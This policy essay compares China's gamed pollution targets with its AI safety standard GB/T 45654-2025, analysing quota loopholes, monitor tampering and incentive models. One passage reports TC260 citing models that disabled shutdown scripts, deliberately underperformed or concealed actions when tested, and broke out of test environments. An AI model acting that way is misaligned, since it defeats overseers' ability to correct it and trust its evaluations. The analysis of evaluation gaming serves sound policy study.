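# Would state-mandated AI safety targets be gamed like China's pollution targets?

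## How China turns a national pollution goal into an official's score

Under the target responsibility system, China passes national goals down the bureaucracy as numerical targets and scores local officials on whether they meet them. The Communist Party developed the system's modern form in the late 1970s, after the Cultural Revolution, when it wanted to steer officials by countable results, such as industrial output, grain sales and births, instead of mass campaigns. Since 2006 the system has also been the government's main instrument against pollution. China has many environmental laws, but Wang (2013) drew on several dozen interviews with officials, researchers and environmentalists in *The Search for Sustainable Legitimacy* and concluded that officials tend to follow a target when it conflicts with a law.

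A government could treat AI safety the same way. It would turn an obligation into a countable target, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, and judge a company or an official by the result. Whether they would game that target as Chinese officials gamed their pollution targets matters only if a government does score AI safety this way, and the pollution record gives no evidence that one will.

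Economists call this a principal-agent relationship. The principal (the central government) sets a task, and the agent (a local official or firm) carries it out but has interests of its own.

### From the plan to the county

A national pollution goal starts in a Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities. Some of a plan's indicators are "expected", meaning that governments should aim for them, while others are "binding", meaning that governments must meet them.

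Central planners divide each binding target among the provinces. Each province divides its share among its cities and state-owned companies, the cities divide theirs among counties, and a few counties divide theirs among townships. In principle, a rich industrial city gets a higher target than a poor rural one. *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* (Kostka and Goron, 2020) found little evidence of this in plan documents or interviews with local officials. Under the 2011–2015 plan, Shandong province told all its cities to cut the energy used per unit of economic output by 17 percent. Its capital, Jinan, then gave the same target to all ten of its counties and districts, urban and rural alike. A water official in Hunan province, the only person in the bureau assigned to allocating targets, told the researchers that the job mostly meant sitting in an office and writing documents. Governments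 did not publish their allocation methods, and many local planners lacked the data to devise one, so a county head could be given a target that nobody had checked against what the county could achieve.

The leader of each place then signs a responsibility contract with the government one level up. Wang describes an unusually strict version in Hebei, the province around Beijing. In early 2008 the leaders of 30 counties and the legal representatives of 30 large polluters, which together produced 65 percent of the province's sulfur dioxide, signed agreements to meet their targets within three years. Inspectors came once a month. A county leader who missed the target would have to "admit responsibility and resign". The province would fire the heads of state-owned companies that missed theirs, and private companies that did so would have to stop production until they fixed the problem.

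It matters which officials sign for the targets. Before 2006, environmental regulators were generally responsible for pollution targets, and they had little influence over anyone else. The 2006–2010 plan made governors, mayors and county heads responsible instead. Environmental officials told Wang that the planning, construction and land bureaus, which had previously ignored them, then began to cooperate.

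The government one level up checks a leader's progress at mid-year and scores the leader annually. The penalty for missing a target depends on whether it is a soft, hard or veto target. Officials can neglect soft targets more or less as they choose, and environmental targets were soft for decades. Hard targets, such as economic growth, are mandatory and count heavily. Veto targets rank highest and traditionally covered birth control and public order. Missing one brings automatic punishment, at least on paper, and cancels the official's other achievements, so even a mayor with the fastest growth in the province cannot make up for the miss. According to Kostka and Goron, most of the binding environmental targets adopted since 2006 have had veto status.

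The party's Organization Departments, which control appointments, use the results to decide officials' careers. Officials who do well relative to their peers can expect bonuses and promotion, while those who do poorly risk fines, transfer or removal. Guangdong province, which tried environmental scoring as early as 1997, barred a city's leader from promotion for five years if the city missed its targets three years in a row.

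The effect of pollution scores on officials' careers is less certain than the rules suggest. *Climate goals for officials + Textile sector + Alcohol industry*, a 2026 briefing from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites a meta-analysis of more than 60 studies in which promotion correlated most strongly with economic performance and only secondarily with environmental performance. The effect may also depend on the post. Every Chinese city has a mayor and a party secretary, and the secretary is nearly always more powerful. *Turning a Blind Eye?* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2018) cites earlier work by Zheng and colleagues in which pollution cuts helped predict the promotion of mayors, while only economic growth predicted the promotion of party secretaries. If that is right, party secretaries have had less career incentive than mayors to reduce pollution, even though they usually have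 more power over it.

China still uses this system and is expanding it. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Wang called target-setting and the evaluation of officials a central part of how China governs the environment. Party rules from July 2025 make the top party and government leaders of each county, city and province primarily responsible for its environment, according to LexisNexis' *China Issues Provisions on the Accountability System for Ecological and Environmental Protection* (2025). In May 2026 the central authorities added a scorecard for the provinces. According to China Daily's *Nation to assess Beautiful China implementation* (2026), assessors mark each province out of 100 and grade it excellent, good, pass or fail. They look at air, water, soil and waste, at how the province has spent its funds, and at public satisfaction. A province that fails must first fix the problems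 by a deadline. The Organization Department may summon its leaders only if it misses that deadline, and anti-corruption authorities can pursue them where necessary. Takshashila Institution's *The Beautiful China Paradox* quotes the measures as making the results an "important reference" for appointments and removals, a much vaguer consequence than a veto.

### Sulfur first, then smog

China had set pollution targets before 2006, but local governments largely ignored them. The 2001–2005 plan called for a 10 percent cut in emissions of sulfur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal, but emissions rose by 27 percent.

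The 2006–2010 plan was the first to make such targets binding. It required cuts of 10 percent in sulfur dioxide, 10 percent in chemical oxygen demand (a general measure of organic pollution in water), and about 20 percent in energy intensity (the energy used per unit of economic output). Wang counts eight binding indicators, half of them on energy or the environment, among the plan's 22 main ones. Kostka and Goron count five binding environmental indicators in that plan, nine in the next, and twelve in the one after. Separate scorecards covered other matters, such as deaths at work.

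Local governments responded mainly by building pollution controls. The share of coal-fired power plants with scrubbers, which remove sulfur from exhaust gas, rose from 10 percent at the end of 2005 to 86 percent at the end of 2010. One province that had two wastewater treatment plants in 2006 built more than a hundred more. Officially, sulfur dioxide emissions fell by 14.29 percent, chemical oxygen demand by 12.45 percent and energy intensity by 19.1 percent. Officials and company managers told Wang they believed pollution really was falling, but Wang thought the data too unreliable to establish how well the system was working.

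The plan left out the pollutant that city residents worried about most. Smog consists largely of airborne particles, which regulators call PM10 if they are smaller than 10 micrometres and PM2.5 if they are smaller than 2.5. PM2.5 particles lodge deepest in the lungs. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing put a PM2.5 monitor on its roof and began posting hourly readings. China had no PM2.5 standard and published no PM2.5 data. One day in October 2011, the embassy's reading exceeded the top of its scale while the city's data rated the air "slightly polluted". Public anger over such discrepancies pushed the government to measure and regulate PM2.5.

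The State Council then set targets in its Action Plan for Air Pollution Prevention and Control of September 2013. Cities had to cut average PM10 by at least 10 percent between 2012 and 2017. For PM2.5, the plan required cuts of about 25 percent in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region, 20 percent in the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai and 15 percent in the Pearl River Delta in the south. Beijing also had to bring its annual average PM2.5 to around 60 micrograms per cubic metre.

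The sulfur target covered emissions, the total tonnage leaving chimneys across a province, which no single instrument can measure. The particle targets were instead based on concentrations, the amount in the air at a given spot, which a rooftop monitor can measure directly. This made the score easier to check, but it also made the score depend on what happened around particular monitors.

### Who took the measurements

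At first, local environmental protection bureaus measured pollution. There were about 3,000 of them, according to Xu, Li and Chen (2024) in *Environmental vertical management reform and data manipulation in the public sector*. The bureaus took technical direction from the environment ministry, but city or county governments set their budgets and hired and fired their staff. A mayor whose score depended on a pollution figure therefore paid and appointed the staff who produced it.

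The central government knew this was a problem. When its inspectors verified the 2006–2010 results, they relied on local readings as little as possible and calculated the emissions instead. Wang gives the arithmetic. Suppose a city emits 100 tons at the start of the plan and has a 10 percent target, so that it must end at 90. If new factories add 10 tons in the meantime, the city has to find 20 tons of cuts:

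required cut = (starting emissions × target) + new pollution

The inspectors estimated new pollution by multiplying a measure of local activity by an emission factor, the amount of pollution assumed per unit of that activity. For sulfur dioxide, the activity was coal use. For industrial water pollution, it was the city's reported economic output. Officials like to inflate output because they earn credit for growth, but under this formula, doing so also increased the amount of pollution their city had to remove.

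Inspectors credited cities with pollution cuts mostly for new equipment and the closure of old factories, using estimates of how well the equipment worked and how many hours it ran. In the places where Wang held interviews, new equipment accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the credited cuts, and closures accounted for most of the rest. Stricter enforcement of emission limits contributed almost nothing. The method bypassed the mayor's staff, but much of a city's credit came from having scrubbers installed, and inspectors could only use documents to check how often the scrubbers ran.

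For air quality in the cities, which instruments can measure directly, the government took another route and gradually moved the instruments out of local hands:

- 1997–2000: Chinese cities began to publish air-quality scores. Wang puts the first group, in 1997 and 1998, at 39 cities; by 2007 there were 86 reporting daily.
- 2001–2010: The central government judged local officials partly on "blue-sky days". As Ghanem and colleagues explain, a day qualified if the city's air pollution index came in below 101, and the two Five-Year Plans of the decade set targets for the share of such days in a year.
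- From 2013: The government built a national network of automatic stations, which send their readings to the centre without a local official handling them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, count 1,497 stations covering 367 cities. City bureaus still ran and maintained the machines.
- 2016: The environment ministry handed the running of the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. In September the central authorities also began moving the local bureaus' monitoring, budgets and senior appointments up a level, starting with pilots in 12 provinces and municipalities.
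- 15 August 2026: The National People's Congress' *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026) came into force. According to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026), it explicitly bans interfering with sampling, swapping samples, altering the conditions around a monitor and inventing records.

Five weeks after the Code took effect, the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, told a national meeting that fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem.

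### Falsification, selective enforcement and paper compliance

A scored target can go wrong in several ways, including fraud, and it helps to distinguish three of them before comparing pollution targets with AI safety targets.

Falsification means knowingly reporting an untrue number or tampering with the instrument that produces it. Fisman and colleagues describe how officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers of air-monitoring stations to lower the particle readings.

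Selective enforcement means applying a rule to some offenders, places or periods but not to others in the same position. Wang reports that Beijing's government closed construction sites near its air monitors on days when it expected pollution to exceed the target.

Paper compliance means producing the documents, equipment or offices a rule requires without achieving the intended result. MIT researchers who studied Chinese power plants in 2008 found that the plants were installing scrubbers but apparently not turning them on.

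Of these three methods, only falsification requires a false report. The monitors near Beijing's closed construction sites could give accurate readings of the air around them, and a plant with an idle scrubber can truthfully report that it has one. An auditor who checked only whether the reported figures were true would catch the gauze in Xi'an but could pass the construction closures and the idle scrubber.

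## China's AI safety rules and the numbers in them

China has no AI counterpart to the sulfur dioxide target. Its AI rules bind companies rather than local officials. But one of the standards behind those rules contains pass marks, sample sizes and quotas, nearly all of which concern what a chatbot may say to the public.

### The rules in force

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. They took effect that August and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model and uses it only in-house is exempt, no matter how capable the model is.

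Article 17 covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Before launch, their providers must carry out a safety assessment and complete a filing, a registration with the CAC. The article sets no pass mark. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the standard for the assessment came from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released in early 2024. A revised version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), became national standard GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025.

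A commercial catalogue of Chinese standards lists *GB/T 45654-2025* as "recommended", so a company may in principle ignore it. Doing so would be unwise, because the standard's introduction describes it as support for filing, testing and evaluation, and a company that fails to file cannot lawfully launch.

Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Services must put a hidden label in a file's metadata, and a visible one on content that could mislead people. Platforms that distribute the content must look for the hidden label and tell users what they find. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, compared four generative AI standards that took effect in 2025 and found that only the labelling standard was mandatory. It is also much easier to check whether a label is there than whether a model is safe. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026)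 reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, and attributes this to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening safety supervision, but it sets no numerical targets for companies. The more important change in the amendments is to the size of the fines.

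| Rule | Who must comply | What counts | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Providers of public generative AI services | A completed safety assessment and filing; lawful content | The company first, then the provincial cyberspace office and the CAC | Warning, public criticism or an order to correct; suspension in serious cases; fines under other laws |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | The same providers, through the filing | Share of acceptable answers, refusals and training data | The company or an assessor it hires; regulators can use the same methods | None of its own, but a poor result can hold up the filing |
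| Labelling rules (2025) | AI services, content platforms, app stores and users who post AI content | Whether the label is present | Platforms and regulators | Penalties under existing laws |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Network operators, including AI services | Violations and their consequences, such as failure to stop banned content | The CAC, police and other regulators | In the gravest cases, up to 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for a responsible individual |

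### What the standard counts

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or promoting terrorism, pornography or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

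To test for these risks, a company builds a question bank, a set of prompts for checking the model's answers and refusals. It draws questions at random and calculates the share of acceptable responses. It also samples the training data.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% |
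| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Is the training data clean? | Not applicable | 4,000 items for human checkers and 10% of the data for software | At least 96% by human check and 98% by software |

The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords to filter data and detect banned content. It should update the list every week and the question banks every month. Before it collects data from a source, such as a website, it must check a sample. It may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

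The 90 percent mark for answers and the 5 percent limit for data sources are in the body of the standard, while the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The 2024 document required the refusal rates but only recommended the bank sizes.

The third test blocks one way to game the second. A model that refused every question about politics would do very well on the questions it should refuse. But the bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, along with subjects such as gender and health, and a model fails if it refuses more than 15 out of 300.

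The 90 percent mark leaves more room, because it is an average over all 31 risks and the standard sets no separate mark for each. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 "core values" and discrimination risks, and 20 on each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. In a bank of exactly 2,000, three risks with the minimum number of questions make up only a small share:

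(3 × 50) ÷ 2,000 = 7.5 percent

A model could therefore give unacceptable answers to every question on terrorism, ethnic hatred and false information, do perfectly on everything else, and still score about 92.5 percent. The refusal test is tighter. Each of the same 17 risks needs at least 20 questions in a bank of 500, or 4 percent, and the model may wrongly answer up to 5 percent. A model that wrongly answered every refusal question on one risk would usually pass, but one that did so on two risks would almost certainly fail.

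Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* notes that TC260 did not change the sizes of the keyword lists and question banks between its 2023 draft and the 2024 document. The 2025 standard kept the same totals, although by then companies were selling agents that carry out tasks as well as chatbots.

Much of the remaining assessment consists of reading documents. For example, to find out whether a company looks for backdoors (hidden flaws that let someone control a model), an assessor checks for a technical plan and records of the work, but does not have to search the model for backdoors.

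### One chatbot's route to the public list

Suppose a company in Zhejiang province wants to launch a chatbot based on its own model. Its staff write the question banks, run the tests and draft an assessment report. Because they write the questions, they can prepare the model for them.

Under TC260's 2024 document, the company marks each provision in the report as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and attaches evidence. If it does not conform to a provision, it can show that it achieved the same effect in another way, or describe its plan to meet the requirement later. The report's conclusion is then that the model partially meets the requirements.

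The company may hire an outside agency or do the assessment itself. If it does the assessment itself, at least three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. The legal representative can sign in two of these roles.

The company then applies to Zhejiang's cyberspace office, submitting the report, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its keyword list and its test questions. Officials review the documents and test the model through accounts that the company provides. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the CAC in Beijing for another review. If the CAC approves it, the service goes on a public list, and the company must display the model's name and filing number in the product. A second company that builds an app on this model generally only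 has to register the app with its own provincial office.

Like the mayors who employed the pollution bureaus, the company produces the first measurement of its own performance. Unlike them, it faces checks by two levels of government before it can launch. It has more freedom after launch. The standard requires another safety assessment after an "important" update, but the company can do this in-house, and an assessor who follows the standard's method only has to check that a record exists.

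It is uncertain how strictly officials apply these rules. In 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. CSET wrote in its introduction that it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models. Some of those companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, helped draft the standard.

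### Catastrophic risks have no pass mark

The tests above are mainly content controls, which measure whether a model produces text or images that the authorities consider unlawful, discriminatory or otherwise harmful. They do not measure whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or whether it could escape its operator's control.

The 2024 document told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no test or threshold to any of these instructions, and the 2025 standard leaves them out.

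An assessor could count a weapons recipe as a danger to national security, which is one of the 31 risks. But the standard doesn't require any questions about weapons, so a company's question bank could meet every quota without one. The method is entirely unsuited to testing for loss of control, because a model that answers 2,000 questions politely may behave differently once it has access to a company's servers.

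TC260 has paid much more attention to these dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document it has published in a new version every September since 2024. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the 2025 version refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

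TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), prepared under the CAC's guidance, adds sections on agents and robots. It warns that AI may already be starting to improve itself in ways that humans cannot predict or control, and calls for work on shared international principles for catastrophic risks. It also cites reports that some models altered or disabled shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down. Others reportedly recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better evaluation. Some reportedly exploited flaws in the test environment and broke into real systems outside it. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations, which the filing system relies on.

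In the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng called Framework 3.0 "not mandatory" but described it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. The 2024 technical document suggests how the framework could still gain force. That document was not a law either, but it gained force because companies needed an assessment in order to file.

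### More tests are coming

On 13 July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry invited companies and experts to help create its own safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre argued that existing frameworks were inadequate and that the industry needed a standardized testing platform to support compliance.

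The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human review with automated attacks and stress tests, including "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Chen reports that it will address 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025, which the same research centre helped to draft, has the same totals, so the benchmark may well reuse its list. If so, it would test the risks already listed more thoroughly but add little on catastrophic ones. The ministry has not announced a pass mark or a penalty, and the benchmark is not currently binding.

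A think tank under the same ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), already runs voluntary assessments, which a company can skip if it expects to do badly. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies could register for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publish results. The tests cover products such as coding models and AI smartphones.

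Compulsory testing may follow. On 29 June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better rules on AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interpreted this as preparation for controlling model releases. In July, TC260 published a draft standard for grading the security of AI applications. China Briefing notes that the public can comment on the draft until September 2027, so it probably won't be final soon. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), on the news site 凤凰网, reported that on 3 November an official of the state planning commission announced that the government was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. The official also promised transition periods to reduce the burden on companies.

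### Local officials have adoption targets but no known safety score

All of these measures assess companies or their products. As of December 2026, no known public document scores local officials on AI safety, so there is no AI equivalent of the public record on pollution targets. An internal document could exist, since Chinese governments do not publish everything about how they evaluate officials.

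The nearest precedent is a set of rules on responsibility for cybersecurity, which the Party's central leadership issued in 2017 and published in 2021. They make the head of each Party committee primarily responsible for cybersecurity in the committee's area or organization. Committees must evaluate this work and send the results to the departments that manage officials, which use them in assessing leaders.

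The rules mainly list failures for which leaders can be punished. One is a cyberattack that disables the website of a city-level or higher government for more than six hours because nobody dealt with it in time. Others include leaks of state secrets or of large amounts of personal data, and attacks on critical infrastructure that seriously disrupt people's lives. Leaders can also be punished for covering up an incident.

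A Party secretary could already be held responsible under these rules if an AI agent caused such a leak or outage. The rules would not cover a dangerous model that had yet to cause an incident. Air pollution is very different, because a monitor produces a reading every hour whether or not anything has gone wrong. The central government can learn little from an incident-based score about a place that has reported no incidents.

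Officials do have numerical targets for AI adoption. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. It set a goal of more than 70 percent "penetration" for new intelligent devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The policy does not explain how to calculate penetration. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) quotes an industry ministry figure of over 30 percent for AI use among major large and medium-sized enterprises, but this is a different measure and can't be used to judge whether the country is on course for 70 percent.

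The AI Plus targets are national goals, and the policy includes no threat to dismiss mayors whose cities fall short. Still, the targets give local governments a reason to promote AI, which also serves their existing interest in economic growth. If Beijing added a safety score, a mayor might have to slow or block local companies whose products helped the city meet its adoption goal. Mayors faced a similar conflict when they had to both expand industry and clean up the air.

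## Why a scored target tempts officials to misreport

If Beijing scored mayors on both AI safety and AI adoption, adoption would probably be easier to measure, and mayors would have a reason to neglect safety. Whether they would also lie about safety depends largely on how much honest results would hurt them and how likely they are to be caught.

### Effort goes where the reward is

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect creative thinking and writing.

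Another of their examples shows how the model works. A builder divides time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and taking care over details, which the homeowner cannot. The homeowner offers

pay = fixed sum + α × measured timeliness

An hour of either activity takes the builder the same effort. If α is above zero, only time spent on speed raises the builder's pay, so the builder spends no time on care. If α is zero, the builder gains nothing by favouring either. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay, so the builder still works a moderate amount and is willing to split the time as the homeowner asks. If a job done without any care is worthless, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed sum, however accurately timeliness is measured.

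This result assumes the two activities compete for the same time. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the first helps both. It is unclear which is true of AI safety. Engineers who train a chatbot to pass a refusal test may learn methods that also help against catastrophic risks, or they may have less time to work on those risks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. China had a rough version of this before 2006, when weak environmental regulators were responsible for pollution and mayors concentrated on growth. Once mayors became responsible for both, they had to divide their attention between them.

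Rewarding a measured result can encourage honest shortcuts, such as a builder hurrying or a teacher drilling students for a test, but it also rewards cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers to the state's basic-skills test to improve her own performance rating. In a footnote, they add that if people waste resources on manipulating the measure, whoever sets the incentive should balance that loss against the gain from real work.

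### How English hospitals gamed their targets

Goodhart's law is the best-known statement of the general problem. In the 1980s the British government tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control, because people change their behaviour when they know their data will be used this way.

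In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood applied this idea to England's National Health Service (NHS). In the early 2000s the government began publishing star ratings for hospitals, ambulance services and other NHS organizations, and managers with poor results were more likely to lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood describe three forms of gaming, all common in the Soviet planned economy.

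The ratchet effect arises when superiors base next year's target on this year's result. Managers then have a reason to hold back, because doing very well earns them a harder target. Bevan and Hood cite an old description of the wise Soviet factory director, who would beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25.

The threshold effect arises when a target rewards people for reaching a line but not for going past it. Those below the line try harder, while those above it can let their performance slip. Cao, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives*, found this effect in Chinese air quality between 2015 and 2019. Each city had to achieve a minimum number of days with good or moderate air, such as 250 a year. The researchers used public daily readings to identify when each city secured its target, and found that the air got worse immediately afterwards, especially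 in cities under strong pressure to grow.

Cao and colleagues do not regard this as gaming. In their view, the central government sets a minimum so that officials can turn to economic growth once they have met it. That is reasonable if the minimum is high enough. Similarly, a 90 percent pass mark for a chatbot's answers gives the company no reward for reaching 95 percent.

Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something the target does not measure. One English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

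Some NHS organizations also falsified their results. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of them had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. One service's graph of response times had a spike at eight minutes, where accurate records would have shown a gradual decline.

Yet the targets also brought improvements. In March 2003, almost no patients in England were recorded as having waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The share was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used the English system. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research, quotes the health writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the approach worked for waiting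 times.

Emergency departments show how real and false improvement can mix. In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours. In an independent survey, only 77 percent of patients said they had been dealt with in that time, but that was up from 69 percent two years earlier.

### A small model of misreporting

The same mixture appears in a simple model of an official with a pollution target. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The official must show a reduction of G, made up of a real reduction a and a false reduction m, so that a + m = G. The cost to the official is

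cost = ½ca² + ½km² + Fm

The parameter c determines how quickly real cuts become expensive, since an official makes the cheapest cuts first. The parameter k determines how quickly lying becomes difficult, since small changes to the records are easier to make than large ones. F is the expected penalty for each falsely reported unit, or the chance of being caught multiplied by the punishment.

The official looks for the cheapest mix. One more unit of real reduction costs about ca, and one more false unit costs about km + F. As long as the real unit costs more, the official saves by replacing it with a false one. The official stops when the two costs are equal:

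ca = km + F

Replacing a with G − m and solving for m gives

m = (cG − F) ÷ (c + k)

This holds when cG is greater than F. Otherwise the official reports honestly and m is zero.

| Case | G | c | k | F | Real reduction (a) | False reduction (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Higher penalty for lying | 10 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Target doubled | 20 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
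| Real cuts ten times as costly | 10 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 0.7 | 9.3 |

In the starting case, half of the reported reduction is false. Raising the expected penalty from 5 to 20 ends the lying and makes the whole reduction real.

Doubling the target increases both real and false reductions. The air gets cleaner, but the false share of the report rises from 50 to 58 percent. With these costs, the official would meet any target up to 2.5 honestly. Each unit beyond that is one-third real and two-thirds false. A government that looked only at the reported figures would think the higher target had been fully met.

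In the last case, where real cuts cost ten times as much, over 90 percent of the reported reduction is false, and the government would have to raise the expected penalty from 5 to 200 to stop the lying. This case is the most relevant to AI safety, because nobody yet knows how to actually protect against catastrophic risks cheaply. But a target for labelling AI-generated content would give companies little reason to lie, because labels cost little to attach.

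The penalty for misreporting depends on whether anyone checks the figures. In a thesis at Bocconi University, Nian studied survey teams that China's National Bureau of Statistics ran independently of local governments. Nian compared counties with and without these teams before and after 2009 and found that the teams significantly reduced manipulation of economic growth figures.

A supervisor who benefits from good results has less reason to check them. Bevan and Hood note that Soviet supervisors had a stake in the same success indicators as the factories they oversaw, so they tolerated gaming or even encouraged it. A Chinese province is in a similar position because it needs its cities' reductions to meet its own target.

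### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the official must reach the target. *The psychology of local officials* (2018), an article on the target responsibility system, provides some support for this by describing a mentality in which officials must avoid any failure. But some officials do miss their targets, and allowing for this changes the effect of a higher penalty.

Suppose that missing the target costs the official 80, however large the miss. In the starting case, the half-false report costs

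(½ × 2 × 5²) + (½ × 1 × 5²) + (5 × 5) = 62.5

so the official prefers it to missing. When the penalty for lying rises to 20, the cheapest way to meet the target is an honest reduction, which costs 100. The official would rather miss the target and cut nothing. Stricter auditing has then replaced a half-false success with an open failure. The central government at least learns that the target was too hard, but the air is dirtier than before.

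If punishment grows with the size of the miss, officials benefit from every real cut in pollution, even when they miss the target. Cao and colleagues found that officials were more likely to be punished for more severe failures. When a city no longer had enough days left to meet its target, its air improved.

The model also treats the target as fixed, whereas a local official may be able to bargain it down. In the starting case, lowering the target from 10 to 6 would lead to about 3.7 units of real reduction and 2.3 of false reduction, both less than with the target of 10. The model also includes only two options, a real reduction everywhere or a false report. An official may have easier options that don't require lying, such as cleaning the air only around the monitor.

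The model also doesn't account for differences between people. Some officials would not lie even if they would benefit, and others have more to gain from a good score. Ghanem and colleagues found that Chinese cities manipulated air quality data more when their party secretary had attended an elite university. Manipulation was associated with a higher chance of promotion among these secretaries and a lower chance among the others. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people with better career prospects have more reason to manipulate their results.

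Bevan and Hood concluded that a significant minority of NHS organizations, between 7 and 33 percent in the studies they cite, gamed their targets. They worried that this share would grow as honest managers learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage. Chinese officials face a similar pressure if their superiors compare them with peers who lie.

### Workplace deaths stopped at the ceiling

China's "death ceilings" are a useful test of the model because deaths ought to be hard to fake. In 2004 the central government began giving each province a maximum number of deaths from workplace accidents. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the results. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman gave the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300. It could report 1,300 deaths without harming its leaders' careers,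 but if it reported 1,301, they probably would not be promoted.

According to Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, Fisman and his co-author collected the provinces' quarterly death counts for 2005 to 2012 from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, and requested unpublished data from the work-safety regulator. They divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a ratio above one meant the province had missed its target. At the end of the year, the ratios clustered at or just below one, with a sharp drop in number above it. The ratios showed no such drop after three quarters, which suggests that officials adjusted the figures late in the year to meet the target.

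Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, roughly what the ceilings required. We can't tell from the bunching how much of this fall was real. A province near its ceiling could have kept its count down honestly by closing its mines in December. But the two economists thought it highly likely that officials had manipulated the reports. They did not claim that deaths went unreported. Fisman suggested that officials had found some other way to adjust the numbers, and compared this to reports that Chicago police had reclassified homicides as natural deaths.

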